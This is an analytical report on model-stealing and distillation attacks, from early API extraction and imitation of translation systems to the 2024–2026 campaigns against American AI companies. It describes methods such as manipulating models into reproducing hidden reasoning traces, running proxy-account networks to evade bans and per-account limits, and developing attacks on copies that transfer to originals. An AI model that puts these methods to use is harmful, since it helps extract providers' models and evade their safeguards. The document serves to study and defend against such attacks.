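capability = P( f̂(x) = y )

Fidelity is the chance that the copy gives the same answer as the original, and capability (Jagielski and colleagues call it task accuracy) is the chance that the copy's answer is correct. Suppose the original labels 90 out of 100 photographs correctly. A copy that gives the same 100 labels has 100% fidelity and 90% capability, while one that corrects only the ten mistakes has 90% fidelity and 100% capability.

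An attacker who plans to evade the original wants fidelity, because an attack that works on a faithful copy will probably work on the original too. Fidelity also helps with membership inference. A competitor wants capability, because the original's mistakes have no value to customers. Capability is the easiest of these aims to achieve, because the copy doesn't have to reproduce those mistakes. High fidelity is hard to achieve. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the attacker had all of the original's training data and settings, but the copy agreed with the original at most 93.4% of the time.

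### What the demonstrations cost

Lowd and Meek, who measured the good-word attack on spam filters, also showed in 2005 that an attacker could recover a simple model by querying it. Ten years later, Amazon, BigML and others offered commercial services that trained a model on data a customer uploaded and answered queries to it over the internet. Some of these services let the customer charge other people for each query. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied four models from two of the services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016).

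| Service | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Census records | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | A survey about steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

Each copy agreed with its original on every input the researchers tested. BigML's minimum price for 1,000 queries was between 10 cents and $5, depending on the subscription, so copying even the steak model could have cost between about 40 cents and a little over $20. The researchers had trained the original models in their own accounts, so this was a demonstration on real services and nobody lost anything. The models were also very simple, and the services made copying easier by returning a precise confidence score with each answer. Without these scores, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries for some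 types of model.

Machine translation was a much harder target. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) obtained German translations of about 4.5 million English sentences from Google, Bing and Systran, and trained their own models on them. On BLEU, which scores out of 100 how closely a translation matches a human one, Google's system scored 32.0 and the copy 31.5. The copies of Bing and Systran came at least as close to their originals. From Nepali into English, the copy of Google's system scored 22.0 and the original 22.1. The best system available to download scored only 15.1, so a thief would have gained most from the Nepali copy.

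Wallace and colleagues estimated that the German data could cost as little as $10. That would rent the cheapest cloud computer they could find for the 6,207 hours needed to collect the translations from a free web page, at one every five seconds. One machine would take more than eight months, but a thief could rent many at once. The estimate holds only if the translation company never blocks the thief, and it excludes the cost of training the copy. Buying the translations through the official services would have cost $6,000 from Bing or $12,803 from Google, still far less than the millions of dollars such a system may have taken to build.

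The copies also helped with attacking the originals. Wallace and colleagues found small changes to a sentence that made a copy mistranslate a chosen word, and 12% to 23% of these changes also worked on the commercial system. Attacks developed on an ordinary translation model worked on Google's system about half as often as attacks developed on the copy. So a copy made for its skill may also have a fair amount of fidelity.

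Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tried to recover a model's parameters themselves. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind, and Eric Wallace was by then at OpenAI. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the last layer of two of its older language models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They recovered it only up to a mathematical transformation, because queries can't determine the exact numbers. The attack also revealed the models' width, which OpenAI had never confirmed and which roughly indicates a model's total size.

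Carlini and colleagues also measured the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800, and kept the results secret at OpenAI's request. They write in one place that they recovered the whole layer of all five models they tried, but according to their notes on the results, they did so only for ada and babbage. They estimated that recovering it for the two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost $2,000 and $8,000.

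The last layer is a small part of a language model. In LLaMA 65B, an openly available model on which Carlini and colleagues checked their method, it has 8,192 × 32,000 parameters, or about 0.4% of the 65 billion total. They saw no obvious way to get beyond this layer and no immediate practical consequences of knowing it. OpenAI and Google still changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. That was sensible, since another research group had found the same weakness independently and a hostile one might have too. Late in 2024, *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* still described what researchers had shown how to steal from large language models as "isolated components", such as this layer or a prompt.

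### Google's trap for Bing

Wallace and colleagues wrote that model stealing was "not merely hypothetical", citing a 2011 dispute between Google and Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The dispute started after Google's engineers noticed in May 2010 that Bing's top result for the misspelling "torsoraphy" was the Wikipedia article on tarsorrhaphy, an eyelid operation. Google showed the same article because it had corrected the spelling, which Bing had not done. In October, Google also saw a marked rise in the overlap between the two engines' top ten results.

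According to *Google: Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results*, on the trade website Search Engine Land, Google's engineers next invented about 100 search terms, such as "hiybbprqag", that had no good results on either engine. They made Google show an unrelated page at the top for each term. From 17 December, about 20 engineers searched for the terms at home in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, with Bing's toolbar switched on, and clicked the planted pages. Two weeks later, Bing was showing the planted pages for seven to nine of the terms. Danny Sullivan repeated the searches himself before publishing his article on 1 February 2011.

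Amit Singhal, who ran Google's search rankings, called this cheating, and eWeek's *Google: Yes, Microsoft Copies Our Search Results* quotes him describing Bing's results as "a cheap imitation". Harry Shum replied for Microsoft the same day in Bing's *Thoughts on search quality* (2011). He wrote that Bing used more than 1,000 signals to rank pages, including the clicks of customers who had agreed to share them, and called the test a "spy-novelesque stunt". The next day, his colleague Yusuf Mehdi wrote in Bing's *Setting the record straight* (2011), "We do not copy results from any of our competitors. Period. Full stop." He compared the test to click fraud.

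The two companies disagreed less about the facts than this suggests. Microsoft collected clicks that its users made on Google's pages, and those clicks could affect Bing's results. The test doesn't show by how much, because Bing had no other signal for an invented word, so even a very weak one could decide the result. In *My thoughts on this week's debate*, Google's Matt Cutts answered that Google had used rare terms because they were the easiest to test, and that it suspected the practice affected many ordinary searches. He also asked why Microsoft didn't stop using the clicks if they mattered so little.

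Cutts also pointed to a Microsoft research paper that describes collecting about 3 million pairs of misspellings and corrections from browser records. The researchers used web addresses to identify when a search engine had suggested a correction and the user had accepted it. Cutts thought they had deliberately targeted Google. Using these corrections would be closer to model extraction than using the clicks was, because it would train one system on another's answers for the same task. However, the paper describes an experiment and doesn't show that Bing used the data.

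Microsoft's reuse of Google's results is well confirmed, because Microsoft admitted using the clicks and outsiders saw the planted results. It is less clear that the reuse was hostile, and even Singhal hesitated to call it illegal. Microsoft picked up some of Google's answers through its own users, but nobody has shown that it copied the system that produced them. Wallace and colleagues therefore go too far when they count this as a case of a company stealing a model.

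### Distillation in 2015 and now

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name, though it credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version. The three Google researchers wanted to reduce the computing needed to run a good model. Averaging the answers of ten models usually gives better results than using one but takes about ten times as much computing, so they trained a single small model to imitate the whole group.

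The small model learns from all of the large model's probabilities and not just from its final choice. A model that recognises a picture of a BMW also gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a much tinier one to "carrot", and from these the small model can learn that cars look more like trucks than like vegetables. Hinton and colleagues made the tiny probabilities larger, so that the small model would learn more from them, by means of a "temperature" T:

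qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the large model's raw score for label i, and qᵢ is the resulting probability. If the scores for car, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 99.75%, 0.25% and 0.005%. A temperature of 5 gives 70%, 21% and 9%.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large model made 67 errors. A smaller model made 146 errors when trained in the ordinary way, but only 74 when trained by distillation. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the distillation data. After they adjusted one setting, the small model still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, despite having been trained without any. They also distilled ten speech-recognition models into one that made no more word errors than the ten working together.

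Google owned both the large models and the small ones, so its researchers could see every probability. A company that trains on a rival's chatbot usually sees only the text. At each step, a model like GPT-4 calculates a probability for each of about 100,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the customer receives only the chosen token. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models, points out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, February 2026) that this makes the 2015 method impossible through today's commercial services. He would call the current practice training on synthetic data, and considers it perhaps the most useful method AI researchers have for everyday improvements. Most of it is uncontroversial, because developers use their own models or have the owner's permission.

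### The imitation models of 2023

In the spring of 2023, several groups further trained LLaMA, a language model from Meta, on answers from OpenAI's models. Stanford's Alpaca was one of the first of these projects, and Vicuna was one of the best known. Vicuna's developers said it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, and many people in the industry concluded that the leading companies would soon lose their advantage. The projects disclosed where their data came from. OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' answers to build competitors, which worried academics for a while, but according to Interconnects, no company has taken action against the smaller developers.

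Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested how much such models gained. They trained copies of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that users had already posted online, so they didn't need to query ChatGPT themselves. At first the copies looked excellent, and paid raters judged about 70% of their answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

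On tests with right and wrong answers, however, the copies did no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes did worse. The largest LLaMA model in the study scored 20 on a set of factual questions before it was trained on the conversations and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the starting model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained copy did so 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One copy explained a machine learning technique in a neat list, but every point was wrong.

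Narrow imitation worked better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 factual questions and answers. Training on these alone raised the larger model's score from 20 to 27, nearly two thirds of the way to ChatGPT's, and the smaller model's from 17 to 22, just over a third of the way. They concluded that a copy can pick up a particular skill but can't make up for knowledge the underlying model never had. They added that if two companies have equally good underlying models, either can easily imitate the other's style and behaviour.

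These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models were small, the training method was basic, and Gudibande and colleagues warned that better methods might change the results. Since then, developers have also begun to train on reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its final answer. A trace shows the student model how to reach an answer, whereas the chat transcripts used in 2023 mostly showed finished answers. Companies often hide the traces of their best models, and Interconnects suspects that Google hid Gemini's because it feared distillation.

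In the 2026 note *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert regards traces as a key step in giving a model its first reasoning habits, especially in a field that is new to it. A great deal of training remains after that, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. Because this later training has grown, he thinks distillation contributes less to the final result than it used to. He also reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. This is a practitioner's judgement and not a measurement, but it suggests that "style, not ability" is too simple a description of current models.

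Gudibande and colleagues also thought that a copy could hardly surpass its original. Lambert gives Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as a counterexample, since it was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus. He thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from versions of Opus.

### Who would do it, and how much would they need?

Tramèr and colleagues expected the thief to be a customer of the service, who might want to avoid paying for each query, learn about the people in the training data, or prepare an evasion attack. Wallace and colleagues added competitors who launch a rival service, and Gudibande and colleagues added academics who need a strong model for research. The businesses that Kumar and colleagues interviewed ranked only poisoning as more damaging than model stealing.

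Researchers agreed less about which models were worth copying. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) thought that nobody was likely to steal a model trained only on public data with no personal information, because the data would give the thief no advantage. That may be true of a simple classifier, but the data is only part of what makes a language model valuable. Its owner has also paid for computing and a long process of refinement, and the makers of Alpaca wanted the results of that refinement. Gudibande and colleagues expected companies with much better underlying models to be fairly safe, and saw more risk for companies that had only added their own training data to a publicly available model.

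How much querying researchers expected an attack to need depended on the target. A few thousand queries were enough to copy a simple classifier, and a few million sentences were enough for a translation system. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues gave no figure for a general chatbot, but they thought copying one would take a dataset closer in size to a model's original training data. They put that data at roughly 1,000 times their own 150 million tokens, or about 150 billion, and doubted that anyone would find collecting that much feasible or worthwhile.

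Most of the research assumed a single attacker with a modest budget, and many of the proposed defences looked for one customer sending unusual queries. Carlini and colleagues noted that an attacker could get around per-customer limits by opening many accounts, and that a provider could only prevent this by pooling all customers' queries, at some risk to privacy. They also asked whether recovering parameters would ever be a greater danger to developers than distillation already was. The campaigns that American AI companies have reported since 2025 all used distillation.

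## The distillation campaigns against American AI companies, 2024 to 2026

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which it said cost about $5.6 million to train. Later that month, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they linked to DeepSeek drawing large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in autumn 2024. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, also spoke publicly about the matter, as Wildeford recalls in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*.

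None of the accusers published the evidence. In September 2025, during the peer review of their R1 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. But they had trained the underlying model on web pages, some of which contained answers from OpenAI's models. A model can therefore resemble ChatGPT in some ways even if its developers never queried ChatGPT, so a resemblance between two models is weak evidence of distillation.

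### The reports of February 2026

A year later, three American companies published accounts within two weeks of each other. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that in 2025 Google saw no direct attacks on frontier models, the most capable ones, by the government-backed hacking groups it tracks, but did see frequent extraction attempts by private companies and researchers. In the one case the report describes, somebody sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to reproduce its reasoning in languages other than English. Google noticed during the attempt and says it protected the reasoning. It did not name the sender.

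The statement about hacking groups covers one year and only the groups that Google follows. Those groups used Gemini a good deal to research targets, write phishing messages and fix their code, but they did not attack the model itself. Both Wildeford and Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, misreport the other half of the finding by including Google among the companies that accused Chinese firms that month. Google placed the extractors "all over the world" and did not single out any country.

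OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China, in a disclosure quoted by Just Security, that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models.

The largest numbers came from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which reported that three Chinese laboratories had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and about 150,000, less than 1%, to DeepSeek.

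Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy services, which run large networks of accounts and pass on their customers' requests. Anthropic says it traced the traffic to them using network addresses and the data attached to each request. It matched that data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced it to particular researchers at DeepSeek. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their services.

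The accuser gave a fairly full account of how it reached its conclusion, but outsiders don't have the evidence behind it. None of the three laboratories had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

### Anthropic's later counts

The White House took up the complaint in April. Michael Kratsios, the head of its science office, alleged in a memo quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, that Chinese campaigns were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". In June, Anthropic told members of Congress that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

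Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, raised the count again and attributed campaigns to seven laboratories.

| Laboratory | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
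| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | |

The five September counts add up to about 190 million, almost twelve times the February total. This sum is only a rough guide, because the counts cover different periods and some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap, so adding them together would count some requests twice.

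Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter took place in May and early June, the larger figure leaves more than 120 million for the following eight weeks, or over 2 million a day. The letter's figure averages 640,000 a day. Either Alibaba's operators more than tripled their traffic after 5 June, or Anthropic later recognised traffic it had missed, but Anthropic doesn't say which.

The word "exchanges" also covers several kinds of use. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if Kimi or a DeepSeek model had written them. This was a kind of unlicensed resale, though Moonshot also saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Zhipu used Claude mostly to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Xiaomi answered its users with its own model, then ran their saved sessions through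 Claude to produce training data. In other exchanges, Claude graded the output of a model in training. The counts therefore measure unauthorised use connected with model-building, and the number of Claude's answers that a new model learned from must be smaller.

They may also miss some copying. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It also says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service offering only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect customers' prompts and the models' responses.

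Google's analysts wrote in February that distillation does not typically put ordinary users at risk. The relayed requests are an exception, but the users they put at risk were the distillers' own customers. One person, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, believed he was using Kimi when he in effect sent an American company the surveillance-camera records of one individual. A technician working with a Russian defence agency's data in effect sent the company live passwords for a government database.

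### The advisory of September 2026

The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September, in the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Anthropic's September report names all of these companies except StepFun, as well as Xiaomi and SenseTime.

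Some of the details cannot be right as written. The agencies state that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the next month. At least eight of the twelve models came out after that:

- Claude 3.7, in February 2025
- the previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the spring of 2025
- Claude Sonnet 4, in May 2025
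- Grok 4, in July 2025
- Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, in August 2025
- Claude Sonnet 4.5, at the end of September 2025

Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also fall outside the agencies' period, unless "mid-2025" includes the autumn. OpenAI has not used the names "GPT-4 Mini" or "GPT-4 Nano", which are also listed. Of the models listed, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available when DeepSeek trained the original R1.

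The agencies describe R1 as "released in early 2025", so their passage, read literally, implies that DeepSeek trained R1 on models that did not yet exist. They may have merged a longer history into one sentence. DeepSeek released a new R1 in May 2025 and several versions of V3 up to December of that year, and the later versions of V3 could have learned from every model on the list.

The list for Moonshot has a different problem, because it includes GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI published that model's parameters in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone download it, change it and use it commercially, and which does not forbid training on its answers. Moonshot needed no false account to distill it and broke no terms by doing so. It hardly belongs in a document about the extraction of "restricted proprietary functionalities". The same list includes GPT-3, whose original versions OpenAI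 had withdrawn in January 2024, well over a year before the agencies say Moonshot's campaign began. (They may have meant GPT-3.5.)

The agencies also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best publicly available model, to train Kimi K3. Kratsios had said so in July, a week after Moonshot released K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Anthropic's report of the same month doesn't support this. Anthropic writes that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable, and the attempt it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. In its account of Moonshot, the only Claude models it names are Opus models. The government may have other sources, or Anthropic may have withheld something.

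These errors suggest that nobody closely checked the lists of models against release dates and licences before three agencies signed them, but they don't show that the accusation as a whole is false. In the entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the models and the skills copied but don't explain how they traced the queries to either company.

China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", EconoTimes reports in *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). China also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

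### OpenAI's July campaign

OpenAI gave its own account on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The operators sought the models' reasoning traces, which OpenAI encrypts and does not show to customers. They manipulated the models into reproducing these in readable form. OpenAI stresses that they did not break the encryption, enter a database or reach other users' stored conversations.

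*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI traced the first low-level activity to 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts matching the pattern from 4,000 users. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, and OpenAI has since fixed the fault.

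OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and says it is unclear whether the rest is related. It published no technical evidence for the attribution and told Johnson that it would share nothing more "for security reasons". Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but his article includes no reply.

Anthropic's September report gives the attribution some support, because Anthropic also accuses Moonshot, along with DeepSeek, of recovering Claude's hidden reasoning by similar means that summer. But the two findings may not be independent. OpenAI says that other companies' models had the same weakness and that it shared information about the incident with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs. If one company's suspicion of Moonshot guided the other's investigation, the agreement between their reports is weaker evidence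 for the attribution.

### What a single account reveals

Dividing exchanges by accounts shows how little each account had to do.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories (Anthropic, February) | 16 million | 24,000 | Not given | 670 | Unknown |
| Alibaba (Anthropic's June letter) | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 1,150 | 26 |
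| Alibaba at its peak | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 | 860 |
| Moonshot's relayed requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 56 | 6 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 2,800 | 280 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 270 | 13 |
| OpenAI's July campaign at its peak | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

(All the figures are approximate except Zhipu's exchanges and account numbers, and Zhipu's row assumes that Anthropic's two mentions of ten days refer to the same ten.)

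Usage varied widely around the February report's average of 670 exchanges per account. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, an average of at least 3,400 each. But a moderately active customer might also have 670 exchanges over a few months. At the peak of the July campaign, each user sent OpenAI two suspicious prompts a day. No limit on the use of a single account would catch that without also cutting off most honest customers. At Alibaba's peak, each account sent one request every 100 seconds around the clock. That is more conspicuous, though a programmer with an automated coding assistant can also send hundreds of requests in a day.

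Judging accounts one at a time also produces too many false alarms. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 4,000 belong to a campaign. A detector that catches 90% of the campaign's accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 3,600 campaign accounts and about 100,000 legitimate ones. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever a campaign's accounts are a tiny share of the total.

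A company can see the pattern only by comparing accounts. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and coordinated their timing. A request that looks ordinary by itself also looks different when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. A laboratory can split its queries between several American companies, so the NSA, CISA and FBI want model providers and cloud platforms to compare their records. Carlini and colleagues had foreseen this need in 2024.

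Comparison is also limited because the proxy services serve many people who have no interest in distillation. Uren describes a market whose customers include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists, who pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. The resellers keep prices low partly by harvesting free trial credits and by selling records of their customers' conversations to model makers. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. In these reports, a "fraudulent account" is one opened under false pretences, and much of its traffic may have been unrelated to distillation.

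### Bans and hidden reasoning

When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. OpenAI bans between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts in coordinated networks each week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese article on OpenAI's November report about its defences. At the upper end, OpenAI's weekly bans roughly equal Anthropic's total for February. These figures measure OpenAI's enforcement, but not whether the distillers are running out of accounts.

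Companies have therefore also tried to make the answers less useful for distillation. OpenAI's main aim, according to its November report *Combatting adversarial distillation*, is to keep exact reasoning traces away from customers. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). According to 新智元, six AI models played the attackers. The improvement against those six is very large, but Zhipu's and Moonshot's engineers have been more persistent than the attackers in a fixed test. Anthropic reports that one laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to see which would work on Claude.

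Anthropic reported in October that its safeguards cut the data distillers obtained by 90% to 99% and the reasoning tokens they extracted by a factor of 10 to 100. These figures probably describe the same result, because a 10- to 100-fold reduction is a reduction of 90% to 99%. The company said the safeguards mistakenly blocked fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests.

Defenses against distillation also hurt honest customers. O'Shei objects to hiding reasoning traces because customers pay for the tokens and need to read them. A trace often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. More troubling, the agencies' advisory proposes that companies "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers so that the data is worth less. A customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Hiding traces and banning accounts also do little to stop the resale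 of other people's conversations, which Martindale considers the harder route to block.

### Documents that anyone can read

The best public evidence that Chinese developers train on American models' answers comes from the developers themselves. In November 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents. AsiaOne carries the article as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

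In one of the papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen further. They also warned that too much distillation could stifle original work. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for small Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, described a similar use of GPT-4o.

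The researchers probably didn't think they were stealing, since they published the details under their own names. The papers confirm that the practice exists and that Alibaba has taken part in it, but they don't confirm the campaigns. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude are 30,000 times the number of answers in the Shanghai paper, and none of the papers Reuters describes mentions false accounts or attempts to recover hidden reasoning.

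Large-scale extraction from American models meets the standard for a confirmed incident, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each saw it on their own systems. Most individual campaigns are single-source incidents, since only the company that received the queries has the logs. The cases against Moonshot and DeepSeek are stronger because the accusations come from OpenAI, Anthropic and the government, but all three share information with one another and none has published its records. The accusation against Xiaomi comes only from Anthropic, and the one against StepFun only from the advisory.

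The companies making the accusations also have a political interest in them. Anthropic argued in its February post that distillation strengthens the case for limits on chip exports to China, and 新智元 reports that OpenAI asked Congress in November for legislation and tighter export controls. That interest is a reason to have the records checked by someone with no stake in the policy, though the accusations may still be right, and Anthropic would be embarrassed if the details in its reports were wrong.

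The evidence that the Chinese state is behind the campaigns is weak. The agencies refer to the government's likely "awareness" of them, but don't say it directed them. In the documents that Reuters read, Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but doesn't tell companies to distill American models.

### How much the copying explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

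In their advisory, the agencies side with the official and argue that the campaigns were so large and sophisticated that distillation must be the core of the companies' strategy. This doesn't follow, because the number of queries shows how much effort a company put into distillation but not how much of its model's ability came from it. The agencies also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek said when it published the figure that it covers only the final training of V3 and excludes the earlier research and experiments.

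Lambert takes a middle position in Interconnects. He calls the benefits "very jagged" because a laboratory with no training process of its own for a skill can gain a great deal from a quick batch of the best model's answers in that area, but may gain little elsewhere. This fits Anthropic's two reports, in which most of the campaigns targeted coding, tool use and long tasks that a model carries out by itself, all of which were new areas for everyone in 2025.

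Experiments by the American companies support the same conclusion. Anthropic says that in its own research distillation brought significant gains in these areas with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. OpenAI trained copies of one student model on different material from a stronger teacher. According to 新智元, the students that received exact reasoning traces generally beat those that received summaries and final answers on tests of cybersecurity skill. The experiment was not designed to show how much better either method is than no distillation. Neither company measured what any rival had gained.

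The amount of data needed to copy a general chatbot is no longer an obstacle. In 2023 Gudibande and colleagues thought a copy might need roughly 150 billion tokens, and they doubted that anyone would collect that many. None of the companies has published a token count, but if an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, which is modest for programming work, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges in three months come to 151 billion tokens. Only some of those can have become training data.

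At least two of the laboratories evidently thought the data was worth having, since Alibaba quickly moved its traffic after a ban and MiniMax switched much of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day. But the data came at a discount of up to 90%, so it could have been worth buying even if it added little. Measuring what it contributed would require retraining Qwen or Kimi without it and comparing the results, which only Alibaba and Moonshot could do.

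### Breach of contract, theft or attack

Google's analysts call distillation without permission a form of intellectual property theft. Reuters writes that distillation is not illegal. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu in July 2026. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft, but made no concrete commitment.

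Breaking a company's terms of service is primarily a breach of contract. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused the three laboratories of violating "corporate law", but in its post Anthropic mentioned only its terms and its regional restrictions. Theft usually means taking something away from its owner, but OpenAI still has its model after someone else has trained on the answers. OpenAI's terms also give customers ownership of the answers they receive, subject to rules on how they use them. American courts have also refused copyright to works that a machine produced without a human author. A trade secret claim looks more plausible for the hidden reasoning, since the companies take steps to keep it secret.

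Anthropic reports that the laboratories got access through proxy services, which open accounts with stolen credit cards and use access keys stolen from legitimate customers. This is theft from the owners of the cards and keys, regardless of how anyone uses Claude's answers.

An American judge made a similar distinction in a case against Anthropic. In June 2025 he ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay the authors $1.5 billion to settle the case. As its critics quickly pointed out, the settlement makes it awkward for Anthropic to accuse others. But the distinction between training on material and how that material was obtained is still useful, and it applies to Claude's answers as well as to books.

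Lambert objects to the phrase "distillation attack". He describes most distillation as "rather benign", with developers using a model to process and refine data they already have. The companies differ on where distillation stops being benign. Anthropic defines illicit distillation as covert, unauthorised and on an industrial scale, while OpenAI's term, "adversarial distillation", requires only that the use be systematic and unauthorised. The Shanghai researchers with their 5,000 published answers plainly don't meet Anthropic's definition, but they may meet OpenAI's.

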